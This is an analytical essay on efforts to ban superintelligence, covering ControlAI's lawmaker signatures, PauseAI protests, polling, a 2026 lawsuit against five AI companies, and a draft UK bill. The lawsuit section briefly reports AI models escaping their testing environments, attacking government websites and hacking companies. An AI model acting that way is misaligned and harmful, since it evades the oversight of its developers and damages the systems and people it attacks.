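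Emails from the public explain only a few of these signatures. ControlAI's British subscribers sent more than 10,000 messages to lawmakers, and lgonza and the co-author credit them with 5 to 10 signatures, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. The emails may also have made it easier to get meetings. Other lawmakers probably had more influence. García Martínez writes that winning the first ten supporters was the hardest part and that growth was then steady up to 40 or 50. After that, supporters introduced their colleagues, and MPs found it easier to join people they trusted. ControlAI's plan relies on this effect, but a lawmaker who signs because a friend has signed may never have examined the argument.

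The briefings seem to have improved. In May 2025, after 70 meetings, only one in three of the lawmakers ControlAI had met had signed. If 61 of the first 126 eventually signed, then about two-thirds of those it met after May 2025 did so, unless some of the earlier ones signed later. Either would reflect well on the method. But the 126 had all agreed to spend 45 minutes on the subject. They make up about 7% of the members of the UK's legislatures, and there is no reason to think that half of the other 93% would sign too.

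The campaign gained supporters more slowly from late 2025, although García Martínez wrote in early 2026 that the message was spreading "faster and faster". Zac Goldsmith became the 90th supporter in November 2025, as ControlAI (2025) announced on social media, so the campaign had gained about eight supporters a month since December 2024. It gained about seven a month from then until February 2026 and about five a month from February to May. At the end of July, Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, still gave the total as "more than 125". Staff may have turned from collecting names to working on the amendment and the bill, which would be a sensible use of their time. Another possible reason is that the lawmakers most open to the argument had already signed.

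### Who signed

Of the 125, 93 sat at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The supporters' list on ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* has 120 different names, five short of the May total, and gives this picture:

| Legislature | Names on the list | Seats | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| House of Commons | 44 | 650 | 7% |
| House of Lords | 44 | about 800 | 5–6% |
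| Scottish Parliament | 16 | 129 | 12% |
| Welsh Parliament (before the 2026 election) | 9 | 60 | 15% |
| Northern Ireland Assembly | 7 | 90 | 8% |

lgonza and the co-author put the overall share at 8.9% of all parliamentarians. That is too high. It would be right if there were about 1,400 parliamentarians, roughly the membership of the two Houses at Westminster, but a quarter of the signatories sit elsewhere. Across all the legislatures the share is about 7%.

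The devolved members can speak and vote on motions, but they cannot ban a technology across the UK or ratify a treaty. Scotland and Wales also held elections on 7 May 2026, two days after the count of 125, so every signatory in those two parliaments had to win re-election to stay.

ControlAI's support is cross-party, as it says, but uneven. The 44 MPs include all four whom the Green Party elected in 2024, all four from the Welsh nationalist party Plaid Cymru, and five of the nine from the Scottish National Party. Together these parties supplied 13 names from 17 seats. Labour, which governs, supplied 25 from the 411 MPs it elected, or 6%. Only three of the 121 Conservatives and one of the 72 Liberal Democrats signed. Government ministers could hardly sign a text that presses their own government to act, which lowers Labour's share, but that constraint does not apply to the two largest opposition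 parties. ControlAI has won its highest share of support in parties with little prospect of forming a government. Its supporters in the Lords, who include several former ministers, have more experience than current power.

### What a signatory has endorsed

The British statement is four sentences long. In the first, signatories acknowledge that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company chiefs have said that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. A lawmaker could accept that these people said so while doubting that they are right. In the next two, signatories give their own judgement, agreeing that specialised AI is useful and that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". In the last, they ask the UK to keep its promise of binding regulation.

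That promise was in Labour's 2024 election manifesto, so a Labour MP who signs is asking the government to do what the party told voters it would do. The text does not call for a ban, a treaty or a limit on computing power.

The sentence about security takes signatories part of the way towards a ban, because it is awkward to call a technology a threat to the world and then let companies build it. Some have followed that logic, including Des Browne, a former defence secretary, who argues in the commentary RUSI published that all governments should in principle be able to agree on a prohibition. But Luciana Berger, a Labour peer who speaks for the campaign, told Ahmed that success would be serious investment in Britain's own AI capabilities, formal recognition of superintelligence as a security threat, and "guardrails". She did not mention a ban, and complained that the UK was falling behind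 in AI development.

ControlAI chose this order deliberately. García Martínez explains that the statement was meant to raise awareness and build a coalition, and that the team turned to the case for prohibition once parliamentarians understood the problem better. That is fair, provided nobody later counts the signatures as support for a ban. ControlAI's home page makes that mistake easy, because it places the link to its supporters directly under a call to prohibit superintelligence. ControlAI also encourages the public to ask their MPs for legislation prohibiting superintelligence. If an MP responded by signing the statement, the constituent might reasonably think the MP supported a ban.

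Lawmakers in Canada sign a stronger text, the Canadian version of ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, which asks their government to seek a ban on developing superintelligence through an international agreement built on the principle of "trust but verify". It defines superintelligence as AI that can autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight and upend international stability. A lawmaker who signed it could not later claim to have wanted only safety tests. The statement doesn't specify where the legal line would fall or what Canada should do if the negotiations failed.

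The English version of ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* for Germany contained the same demand for a prohibition and listed one supporter, Matthias David Mieves. Someone had evidently adapted it in a hurry, because the text still had Canada doing the negotiating and included an invitation for members of the House of Lords to sign. The page is too unfinished to be much evidence of German opinion.

Canada allows a rough estimate of how much the stronger wording reduces the share of briefed lawmakers who sign. AI Governance Tracker's *Cross-party MPs and senators back ControlAI campaign to prohibit superintelligent AI* reports that more than 30 MPs and senators supported the launch. ControlAI's own page lists 13 names. One of them, Martin Champoux, signed on behalf of all the MPs of the Bloc Québécois, which won 22 seats in 2025, and counting each Bloc MP brings the total above 30. By then ControlAI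 had briefed more than 120 Canadian MPs and senators in just over nine months. About one briefing in nine had led to a personal signature, or one in four if every Bloc MP counts. In the UK the comparable figure was one in three after six months and is now close to one in two.

The Canadian campaign is younger, and many of those 120 lawmakers had probably met ControlAI before there was a statement to sign, so the gap may shrink. Part of it may well remain, since people sign weaker texts more readily. The Canadian list is nonetheless better evidence of support for the campaign's actual goal. It includes two former cabinet ministers, Steven Guilbeault and Jonathan Wilkinson, and an entire parliamentary party has committed itself, which has not happened in Britain.

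The British equivalent is the September 2026 letter in favour of Sobel's bill, which more than 70 MPs and peers signed. Some of them, such as John McDonnell and Arlene Foster, had signed the earlier statement. At least one, the broadcaster Floella Benjamin, was not on ControlAI's list. Even if all the other signatories were on it, about 20 of the 93 Westminster signatories did not sign the letter. Stan does not record why, and some may simply have missed the email. 70 is therefore a safer count of the supporters of a prohibition at Westminster than 125. That is about 5% of the two Houses, but it is still a remarkable change from 2023, when the US congressman Ted Lieu was apparently the only sitting legislator anywhere to have signed a warning about extinction from AI.

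### How the campaign compares with others

lgonza and the co-author wanted to know whether 125 signatures in 16 months was unusual, so they compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. They chose campaigns that differed in size, method and subject, and for each they estimated how many supporters it won, how quickly, and with how many staff working on Parliament. They also recorded what advantages it started with, such as founders with political contacts or a sympathetic public. ControlAI had none of the six advantages on their list, and each of the others had at least one.

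They found that ControlAI recruited about 94 parliamentarians a year, or 31 per staff member working on Parliament. Only two campaigns matched its pace. The People's Pledge, which demanded a referendum on EU membership, won the support of 87 MPs in about a year from 2011. The Big Ask, run by the environmental group Friends of the Earth from 2005, persuaded 412 MPs to sign a parliamentary motion for a climate law. Zero Hour, which has campaigned for a Climate and Nature Bill since 2020, is the closest to ControlAI in size and structure, and recruited about 45 parliamentarians a year.

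The ranking changes when the campaigns are compared on the same basis. The People's Pledge and the Big Ask counted only MPs, while ControlAI's total includes peers and members of the devolved legislatures. The rates below use the figures that lgonza and the co-author collected.

| Campaign | What supporters did | All supporters per year | MPs per year | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Signed a statement for binding regulation | 94 | about 35 | No law by May 2026 |
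| Zero Hour | Backed a specific bill | 45 | about 35 | No law after five and a half years |
| People's Pledge | Backed a referendum | 87 | 87 | Referendum in 2016 |
| Big Ask | Signed a parliamentary motion | about 118 | about 118 | Climate Change Act 2008 |

Among MPs, who matter most for passing a law, ControlAI was no faster than Zero Hour and much slower than the other two. ControlAI's advantage in efficiency is also doubtful. Zero Hour gained 45 supporters a year with one or two staff working on Parliament, which is 22 to 45 per staff member, and ControlAI's 31 falls within that range. García Martínez dates the first briefings to September 2024, three months earlier than the comparison does, and counting from then lowers ControlAI's annual rate from 94 to about 75.

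ControlAI deserves credit for doing this with a danger that most lawmakers had never considered. When Zero Hour began, by contrast, Parliament had already passed a climate act and declared a climate emergency. But the difficulty of the task is hard to score. lgonza and the co-author rate the commitment ControlAI asks of lawmakers as "high", the same as Zero Hour's, although Zero Hour's supporters endorse a bill and ControlAI's signatories endorse a promise that the governing party had already made.

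The comparison has other problems. One of the eight campaigns collected pledges from local councillors and another from voters, so neither recruited parliamentarians. A third, Results UK, counts membership of parliamentary interest groups, which takes a lawmaker almost no effort. The comparison also includes only well-known and relatively successful campaigns. That makes ControlAI's speed look more impressive, but it leaves out the lists of supporters that came to nothing, so nobody can use the comparison to estimate how often a list becomes a law.

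The authors disclose their ties to ControlAI. Some of its staff founded Torchbearer Community, and ControlAI could comment on the draft before publication. They conclude that funding ControlAI is among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction, but concede that they cannot separate the effect of the method from the skill of the people using it, or know how many lawmakers would have been persuaded without a briefing. Few would have signed a text that nobody had offered them, so the briefings surely caused most of the signatures. The comparison is least encouraging on the separate question of whether signatures bring a ban closer.

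Zero Hour has the support of 192 MPs, more than four times as many as ControlAI, but its bill is not law. The Big Ask won its law with signatures from 64% of MPs on a motion that committed them to little. It also had about 200,000 people writing to their MPs and a coalition of more than 100 organisations. The People's Pledge had fewer MPs, but 81 Conservatives defied their leaders in October 2011 and voted for a referendum, which threatened the governing party from within. The Big Ask and the People's Pledge could both make it politically damaging for ministers to refuse. ControlAI has not yet shown that it can do this, and it mainly meets backbenchers, while the AI industry directs most of its effort at ministers.

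### The nuclear pledge

The best precedent for collecting lawmakers' signatures in support of an international ban comes from the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), a coalition that helped bring about the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. After 122 states voted to adopt the treaty in July 2017, ICAN asked legislators around the world to pledge to work for their own country's signature and ratification. This commitment is more specific than either of ControlAI's, because the treaty already existed and the signatories promised to act. Well over a thousand legislators have signed, many of them in countries that rely on American nuclear weapons for their defence.

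The pledge has not brought any of those countries' governments into the treaty. By the end of 2025 more than 70 states had joined, but no NATO member had, and neither had Australia, Japan, South Korea or any of the nine nuclear-armed states.

Iceland is the hardest case for people who believe pledges work. Katrín Jakobsdóttir signed ICAN's pledge and became prime minister in November 2017, but Iceland, a NATO member, did not join the nuclear ban treaty during her more than six years in office. She governed in coalition with parties firmly committed to NATO, and her individual promise did not bind them.

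Australia moved a little further. In 2018 Anthony Albanese persuaded the Labor Party's conference to commit a future Labor government to signing and ratifying the treaty, after taking account of issues such as verification. After he became prime minister in 2022, Australia switched from voting against the annual United Nations resolution supporting the treaty to abstaining, and it sent observers to the treaty's meetings, but it had not signed by the end of 2025. In the Netherlands, before the pledge existed, members of parliament pressed the government into attending the 2017 negotiations. The Netherlands was the only NATO member to take part, and it cast the only vote against the final text.

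So lawmakers' commitments produced only an abstention, some observers and a seat at the negotiations. Governments made concessions that were easy for them, but refused any that would have strained their alliance with the United States. A campaign against superintelligence could expect similar treatment from Britain or Canada if Washington opposed a ban, since both depend on the US for defence and for most of the AI they use.

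ControlAI has one advantage over the campaign against nuclear weapons. Allies of the United States have relied on nuclear weapons for protection for decades and would have to give up something they believe keeps them safe. No country yet relies on superintelligence, so a government would be renouncing something it has never had. That advantage will weaken if ministers come to see more capable AI as essential to their countries' security, which gives the campaign a reason to hurry. Britain has not yet had a test like Iceland's, in which somebody who signed as a backbencher holds the office that could act on the signature.

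## What do protests, petitions, polls and lawsuits add?

A briefing can persuade a lawmaker that superintelligence is dangerous, but it gives them little reason to fight for a ban if voters never mention the subject. The AI industry also has much better access to decision-makers. lgonza and a co-author counted at least 530 AI-related meetings between British ministers and the industry or its allies from late 2024 to late 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI. Public pressure is meant to offset some of that imbalance.

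PauseAI UK takes the American sugar lobby as one model. It quotes a politician who got calls from workers and mayors for five weeks after threatening the industry. The chapter imagines 10,000 dedicated volunteers doing the same for AI, with 20 in each constituency who write to their MP and all turn up to the same meeting. Twenty in each of the UK's 650 constituencies would be 13,000 volunteers. The chapter is still tiny by comparison, and in early 2026 it spent about £100,000 a year. The sugar callers also kept calling because their own jobs were at risk, whereas extinction would affect everyone, so each person can leave the calling to others.

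There is good evidence that protests can change votes. Andreas Madestam and colleagues (2013) studied the rallies that the Tea Party, a conservative American movement, held on 15 April 2009. Where it stayed dry, rallies were bigger than where it rained, Republicans did better in the 2010 elections, and sitting members of Congress voted more conservatively afterwards. Rain that day was unrelated to local politics, so the rallies themselves probably made the difference. But the Tea Party could also threaten politicians with defeat in their own party's primaries, and no AI campaign has that power yet.

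### PauseAI's protests

Foot (2026) reports in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* that two people came to PauseAI UK's first protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023. About 300 joined its march past AI companies' offices in King's Cross on 28 February 2026. PauseAI (2026) asked the companies' chief executives to publicly support a pause, as a first step towards binding international regulation.

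That march was the largest until 21 November 2026, when PauseAI led a crowd from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street and called for a moratorium on advanced AI until there were verifiable safety protocols and democratic controls. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) puts the turnout at around 1,000, while *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*, from the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı, gives it only as "hundreds".

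PauseAI UK claims that turnout doubles every seven months. At that rate, the 300 marchers in February 2026 would have become roughly 700 by late November, so a crowd of 1,000 would exceed the trend. A commenter on the chapter's annual review doubted that there was a trend, because turnout was flat between November 2023 and May 2024 and dipped in February 2025, and because half of the February 2026 marchers came from Pull the Plug, a group concerned with AI's existing harms. If only the other 150 or so marched for a pause, a November crowd of 1,000 would be a bigger jump, but the earlier growth would be less regular.

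The November rally also followed a surge in sign-ups. Foot reports that tens of thousands of people signed up to the campaign within days in September, after AI agents had hacked companies and a researcher had resigned with a public warning. Even if only 20,000 signed up, a crowd of 1,000 is 5% of that number. PauseAI UK sees its job as turning existing worry into action, but most of the people who signed up did not march.

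Protests in the United States have been smaller, at least in any one place. Coinlive's *San Francisco Streets Become A Stage For AI Opposition* (2026) reports that nearly 200 people marched past Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI on 22 March. The organiser, Stop the AI Race, wants companies to pause if all the major ones do. Torrez's *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (2026) reports that about two dozen people came to a rally under the same name outside a technology conference on 17 September.

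| Date | Place | Organisers | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Google DeepMind, London | PauseAI UK | 2 |
| June 2025 | Google DeepMind, London | PauseAI | about 75, by a commenter's estimate |
| 28 February 2026 | King's Cross, London | PauseAI UK, Pull the Plug and others | about 300 |
| 22 March 2026 | AI company offices, San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | nearly 200 |
| 20 October 2026 | 50 US cities and campuses | Irreplaceable | about two dozen at OpenAI |
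| 21 November 2026 | BBC to Downing Street, London | PauseAI | hundreds to about 1,000 |
| 5 December 2026 | BBC to Downing Street, London | Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug UK | hundreds |

The October walkout drew on a much wider range of organisations. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and trade unionists founded Irreplaceable, which began work in August 2026, according to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026). Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 22 partners, including National Nurses United, the Women's March and Public Citizen, a consumer group. Such a coalition could reach many more voters than PauseAI can, but its supporters also have other grievances. Some protesters outside OpenAI carried placards calling for water for people instead of data centres, and the December march in London also opposed the growth of data centres. A government could satisfy many of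 these protesters with planning rules without restricting the development of superintelligence.

PauseAI describes the pause as a means it would give up for a better one, but argues that a movement needs a single clear demand and cannot rally behind a hedged list of policies. PauseAI UK adds that having the demand in its name protects the demand from being diluted. That protection is limited, since Anadolu Ajansı's account of the November march describes people asking for stricter regulation and never mentions a moratorium.

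### Smaller requests to lawmakers

The action that seems most likely to have influenced a company had a much more modest goal than a pause. In August 2025 PauseAI UK published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, which 63 British politicians signed. The signatories accused the company of breaking the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises that AI developers had made at a summit in Seoul the year before. Time magazine, reporting on the letter, established that Google had not let the UK's AI Security Institute test its Gemini 2.5 Pro model before release. A couple of months later, Google gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro.

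PauseAI UK presents the sequence as notable but does not claim that the letter caused the change. Google may have intended to give access anyway. Still, the request was likely to succeed because it was specific, easy for the company to meet, and about a promise already made. Several of the MPs who signed also spoke in a parliamentary debate on AI safety that December. PauseAI UK had proposed the debate, sent a memo to every MP and drafted some of the speeches.

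Other events are harder to link to any result. In October 2025 the chapter screened a documentary in Parliament about a failed Californian AI bill, and the commenter who questioned its growth figures recalled hearing that only one or two MPs attended. In February 2026 PauseAI trained activists in Brussels and held a conference in the European Parliament, where Brando Benifei, an architect of the EU's AI Act, spoke. For the Brussels protest, PauseAI (2026) demanded that the EU open negotiations on a global treaty. Benifei himself suggested that the code of practice under the existing act could also cover AI that companies use internally. This would help regulate precursors such as automated AI research, but it falls far short of a treaty.

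PauseAI UK also lobbies for modest laws. It is currently campaigning for a bill on liability for harm from AI, which it considers the most useful law Britain could realistically pass soon.

### What experiments say about protest

PauseAI commits itself to non-violence and a measured tone. Stop AI, a separate group, has gone further, and police in San Francisco have arrested members for blocking the entrance to OpenAI's offices. Research on other movements suggests that such tactics reduce support for the groups that use them but may help their more moderate allies.

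Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff (2020) ran six experiments in which participants read about protests for causes such as animal rights. In all six, people supported a movement less when its activists blocked roads or damaged property, mainly because they identified with the activists less. In five, they also supported the cause itself less. The same tactics attract the most publicity, a trade-off the researchers call the activist's dilemma.

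Two years later, Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg tested how a radical group affects support for a moderate group campaigning on the same issue. Across two experiments with 2,772 participants, radical tactics by one group raised support for the moderate one, which looked more reasonable by comparison. A radical agenda without radical tactics had no such effect. This casts doubt on the idea that asking for a full ban automatically makes a milder demand more attractive.

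Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern outside the laboratory. They surveyed the same 1,415 British people before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25 motorway around London in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group. The study had no randomly chosen comparison group, so it is weaker evidence of causation than the experiments.

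None of these studies concerned AI. Most people already had a view on climate change or animal rights, but many have never considered superintelligence, so their first impression of the campaign could matter more. PauseAI's orderly marches seem the safer choice for winning sympathy, but few people hear about a quiet march of several hundred.

### Messages from constituents

Writing to a representative takes less effort than marching, so many more people do it. From December 2024 to January 2026, more than 30,000 people in the US and UK used ControlAI's online tools to send more than 160,000 messages to lawmakers, about five each. Most went to American politicians. British subscribers make up about a quarter of the group's mailing list but have sent only about 10,000 messages. This is probably partly because Americans have three members of Congress to write to, while Britons have one MP.

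Those British emails won only an estimated 5 to 10 signatures on the campaign statement. At the success rate that lgonza and the co-author report, ControlAI's 160 meetings would have won about 78 signatures. But emails are much less work for the staff, and they might affect more than signatures. In a field experiment by Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole (2015), constituents phoned randomly chosen legislators in Michigan about an anti-bullying bill. The calls made a legislator about 12 percentage points more likely to support it. Few people oppose an anti-bullying bill, so the effect would probably be smaller for a ban that a rich industry opposes.

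Persistent pressure from local supporters seems to achieve more than a burst of messages. Zero Hour, a climate campaign backed by 192 MPs, relies mainly on pressure from its more than 75,000 registered supporters. Scale alone may not be enough. Greenpeace volunteers knocked on 50,000 doors before the 2024 election and the campaign collected pledges from 223,737 voters, but lgonza and a co-author judge its direct engagement with Parliament modest.

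### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, published the largest petition for a ban, the Statement on Superintelligence, on 22 October 2025. The one-sentence statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until, as Scher and colleagues report, scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and there is "strong public buy-in".

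The statement doesn't specify how to judge whether either condition has been met. It leaves open which scientists would have to agree, how many could dissent, and whether the public means one country's voters or everybody. These omissions were probably deliberate, since a short text can attract people who would disagree about the details. Its early signatories included the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump. Lawmakers would have to settle everything the statement leaves out, and the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues is one attempt to do so.

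The two conditions also treat safety and public consent separately. Even if scientists agreed that they could control a superintelligence, a government could not lift the ban until the public accepted the technology. This addresses the concern of people who object to AI companies deciding humanity's future even if the technology works.

Several hundred prominent people had signed at the launch. Scher and colleagues put the total at tens of thousands in late 2025, and it later passed 100,000. In March 2023, the institute had published an open letter asking AI developers to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. More than 30,000 people signed, and no leading developer paused. The later statement calls for a prohibition instead of voluntary restraint, but signatures from the public do not oblige governments to respond either.

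### How much the polls prove

Campaigners cite polls to show that the public already supports a ban, but the results depend heavily on the question. In a January 2025 YouGov survey of 2,344 British adults for ControlAI, 87% supported a law requiring developers to prove their AI systems safe before release, and 60% supported outlawing the development of AI smarter than humans. The same people answered both questions, so the 27-point gap comes from what they were asked to support. Requiring proof of safety sounds like the rules for medicines or cars, whereas outlawing a technology sounds final.

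In the Future of Life Institute's own survey of 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025, 64% said that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or that it should never be developed. Only 5% wanted fast development without regulation. Because the 64% includes people who would accept superintelligence under some conditions, it is fair evidence of support for the institute's statement, which has conditions, but weaker evidence of support for a permanent ban.

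Both sponsors wanted high numbers, but other pollsters find the same caution. In spring 2025 Gallup surveyed more than 3,000 American adults with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants the US to stay ahead of China in AI. In that survey, 80% preferred to keep rules on safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9% preferred speed. About four in five also thought it important for the US to have more advanced AI than other countries. A national ban would force people to choose between safety and that lead, a choice they don't face in polls about safety alone.

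Voters also cared far less about the issue than these majorities suggest. When Gallup asked Americans an open-ended question in 2025 about the country's most important problem, only about 1% mentioned AI or technology. Politicians can safely ignore a majority that votes on other issues. All of these surveys predate the alarm of autumn 2026, which has surely made the issue more important to some people, though their concern may fade as news coverage does.

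Majority support does little by itself. A YouGov poll found 61% in favour of a referendum on the European Union before the People's Pledge campaign began in 2011, but the government acted only when it risked losing Conservative MPs and voters. Almost the same share later favoured outlawing smarter-than-human AI, but no sizeable British party has yet made a ban on superintelligence a reason for MPs or voters to switch parties.

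### The lawsuit against five AI companies

Legislatures can ignore petitions and polls, but a court has to respond to a complaint. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court. They asked a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The plaintiffs are Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, filed the case for them.

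The Alliance's part in the suit is surprising because its head, Brendan Steinhauser, had asked for a more measured approach when Sanders and Casar proposed their ban in September. Two months later, the Alliance asked a court to impose something at least as drastic and to do so sooner.

No American law forbids building superintelligence by name, so the plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful and unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that the complaint calls unlawful:

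- recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems;
- developing artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people across the board, or superintelligence;
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks;
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers;
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

The complaint also argues that the companies are creating a public nuisance, meaning a harm to public health or to people's use of their property. It cites incidents in which AI models escaped their testing environments and attacked government websites. It uses statements by the companies' leaders as evidence against them, including Dario Amodei's estimate of a one in four chance that the future with AI goes "really, really badly".

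Private plaintiffs can use the Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property themselves. This is why the nonprofits claim that they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023. If the plaintiffs win, the judge can order the companies to change their conduct but cannot award damages, which suits groups that want a halt rather than compensation.

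Winning the whole order will be the hardest part. Amodei's estimate shows that he thinks the danger is real, but not that his company is breaking the law. A judge may well decide that stopping an entire industry over a catastrophe that has not happened is a matter for Congress or the state legislature. The claim about hacking looks stronger, because breaking into computers is already illegal and the plaintiffs can point to incidents. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) mentions bioweapons and cyberattacks in its headline, but not extinction. A narrower order against systems that hack or escape would be a real restriction, though companies could still train more capable models.

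By 13 November no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled. Cases like this can take years. If this one survives the companies' first attempts to have it dismissed, the plaintiffs could demand internal documents about risks and incidents, which might help lawmakers whatever the verdict.

State governments are trying something similar. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that Florida, which had sued OpenAI in June, asked a judge in September to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. The motion was still pending in November. After Florida's request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, but it did not say the lawsuit was the reason. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October over harm to users. They want financial penalties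 and an order against self-improving AI unless the company can ensure it is aligned with human values. State attorneys general have more resources than nonprofits and do not have to prove they lost money.

Lawsuits can also work against a pause. In September, subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down. A company that halts because a court order or statute requires it has a defence against that claim. But a Californian court could bind only the companies in the case, and developers in China would be free to continue.

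## How would a national ban serve as the first step?

Unlike a court order, a statute covers every developer in the country, but it doesn't cover developers abroad. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* presents a British ban as only a first step toward an international agreement. In September 2026, Alex Sobel introduced that bill in London, and Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced their own ban in Washington.

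### The case for going first

Campaigners expect a national ban to help win an international treaty. Other parliaments could copy the ban's text. Ministers would have a legal duty to negotiate a treaty, when they might otherwise have praised the idea and done nothing. Diplomats could ask other countries to stop developing frontier AI without being told that companies at home are still racing to build it.

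Sobel adds that a country loses nothing by renouncing superintelligence before its rivals do. He wrote in PoliticsHome that it "would not be a weapon a country could possess and wield", because it would threaten the country that built it as much as any other.

Historical evidence is mixed on whether a national ban helps bring about an international one. The United States banned most aerosol sprays containing CFCs in 1978, nine years before the Montreal Protocol limited the chemicals worldwide. By 1986 American manufacturers backed international limits, partly because they feared that Congress would otherwise tighten the rules on them alone. A national ban might similarly lead AI companies to support a treaty.

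President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union. His decision helped to produce a convention against them, which both countries signed in 1972. But the convention had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly built a huge biological weapons programme after signing it.

The closest British precedent is the Human Reproductive Cloning Act of 2001. Parliament passed it in about two weeks, before anybody had cloned a person, and many other countries also adopted bans. No treaty followed, because governments at the United Nations could not agree whether to ban cloning for medical research as well. In 2005 they settled for a non-binding declaration, which Britain voted against. National bans can therefore spread without leading to a treaty, and a dispute about scope can prevent one even when governments agree on the main prohibition.

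The cloning law was also much easier to write because it banned an act that a court can recognise. It made it a crime to place in a woman an embryo created by any means other than fertilisation, whereas Sobel, Sanders and Casar have to forbid a kind of machine that nobody has built.

### The British bill

ControlAI wrote the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer. Its published draft, dated May 2026, has 42 clauses. The first clause sets out three purposes: to prevent the development of superintelligence in the UK, to monitor and restrict its precursors, and to make demonstrable progress towards an international ban.

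Clause 3 defines superintelligence by the threat a system poses to the state rather than by its intelligence. A system that outperformed every scientist would be legal if it posed no such threat, but a much narrower one that could disable the police might be banned.

Clauses 4 to 6 divide the precursors into resources, skills and "accelerants", and later clauses treat each group differently.

| What the bill covers | Examples | Rule | Heaviest penalty |
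|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Computing capacity for AI | Designated suppliers keep a register of customers; all suppliers report suspected offences | Civil penalty |
| Skills | Autonomous hacking, harmful manipulation, acquiring money, developing weapons | Developers take precautions against material improvement | A fine for neglecting the precautions; life in prison for seeking the improvement |
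| Accelerants | Automated AI research | Nobody may intentionally pursue them | Life in prison |
| Superintelligence | Any system that meets the definition | Nobody may develop, deploy or operate it | Life in prison |

The precautions on skills would include filtering training data and making sure training does not reward dangerous behaviour. Before imposing them, the home secretary would have to explain to Parliament which threats they address and why they go no further than necessary, and review that explanation at least every six months.

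The main offence, in clause 7, is broader than the bill's title suggests. It covers intentional work designed to develop superintelligence or to facilitate its development, and "facilitate" includes any work designed to materially improve a precursor skill. Someone who set out to build a better autonomous hacking system could therefore face life in prison without ever thinking about superintelligence. A good purpose would be no defence, so a security firm that wanted the system to find and fix flaws in its clients' networks would also be committing an offence. The ban also binds the Crown, which would presumably stop Britain's own intelligence agencies from developing such tools.

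Recklessness is also enough for a conviction. If someone's work has materially improved a precursor skill, the court must presume a substantial risk of developing superintelligence. The prosecution would still have to show that a reasonable person with the same expertise would not have gone ahead. The court could give credit for extra precautions, but not for those meant to manage the risks of superintelligence once it exists, such as a company's research on keeping it under control.

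The ban on automated research applies only if no person has specified or approved the work before each main stage. For precursor skills, the drafters made clear that token human involvement does not count, but they did not say this for automated research. A company could perhaps comply by having an employee approve each stage with a click.

Companies that commit the main offences would face a fine of £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Inspectors could enter premises and test AI systems without the developer watching. The home secretary could order a company to stop an activity before any trial. Staff who reported offences in good faith would have immunity.

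Under clauses 32 to 35, the government "must seek to secure" a worldwide ban by treaty, with inspections, a way for other states to join later, and measures to induce them to do so. Ministers would have to convene or co-convene an international meeting in each half of the year and report annually to Parliament on their progress. They would be required to engage only the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and could choose whether to talk to China.

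This duty only requires ministers to try, so a reluctant minister could fulfil it by holding two unproductive meetings a year. The annual report still matters because it would force ministers to state their negotiating objectives and would give MPs a regular occasion to ask why nothing had happened.

MPs would also have to correct slips in the draft. For example, the clause setting fines for neglecting the precautions refers to the wrong subsection.

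### What the ban would stop in London

Britain's main stake in frontier AI is Google DeepMind, which is based in London. Google has most of its computing power in other countries, so a ban limited to British data centres would barely affect it. Clause 38, however, covers work if a substantial part of the technical, computational, operational or organisational steps takes place in the UK, so a London team that designed a model and directed its training in Iowa would probably be subject to the law.

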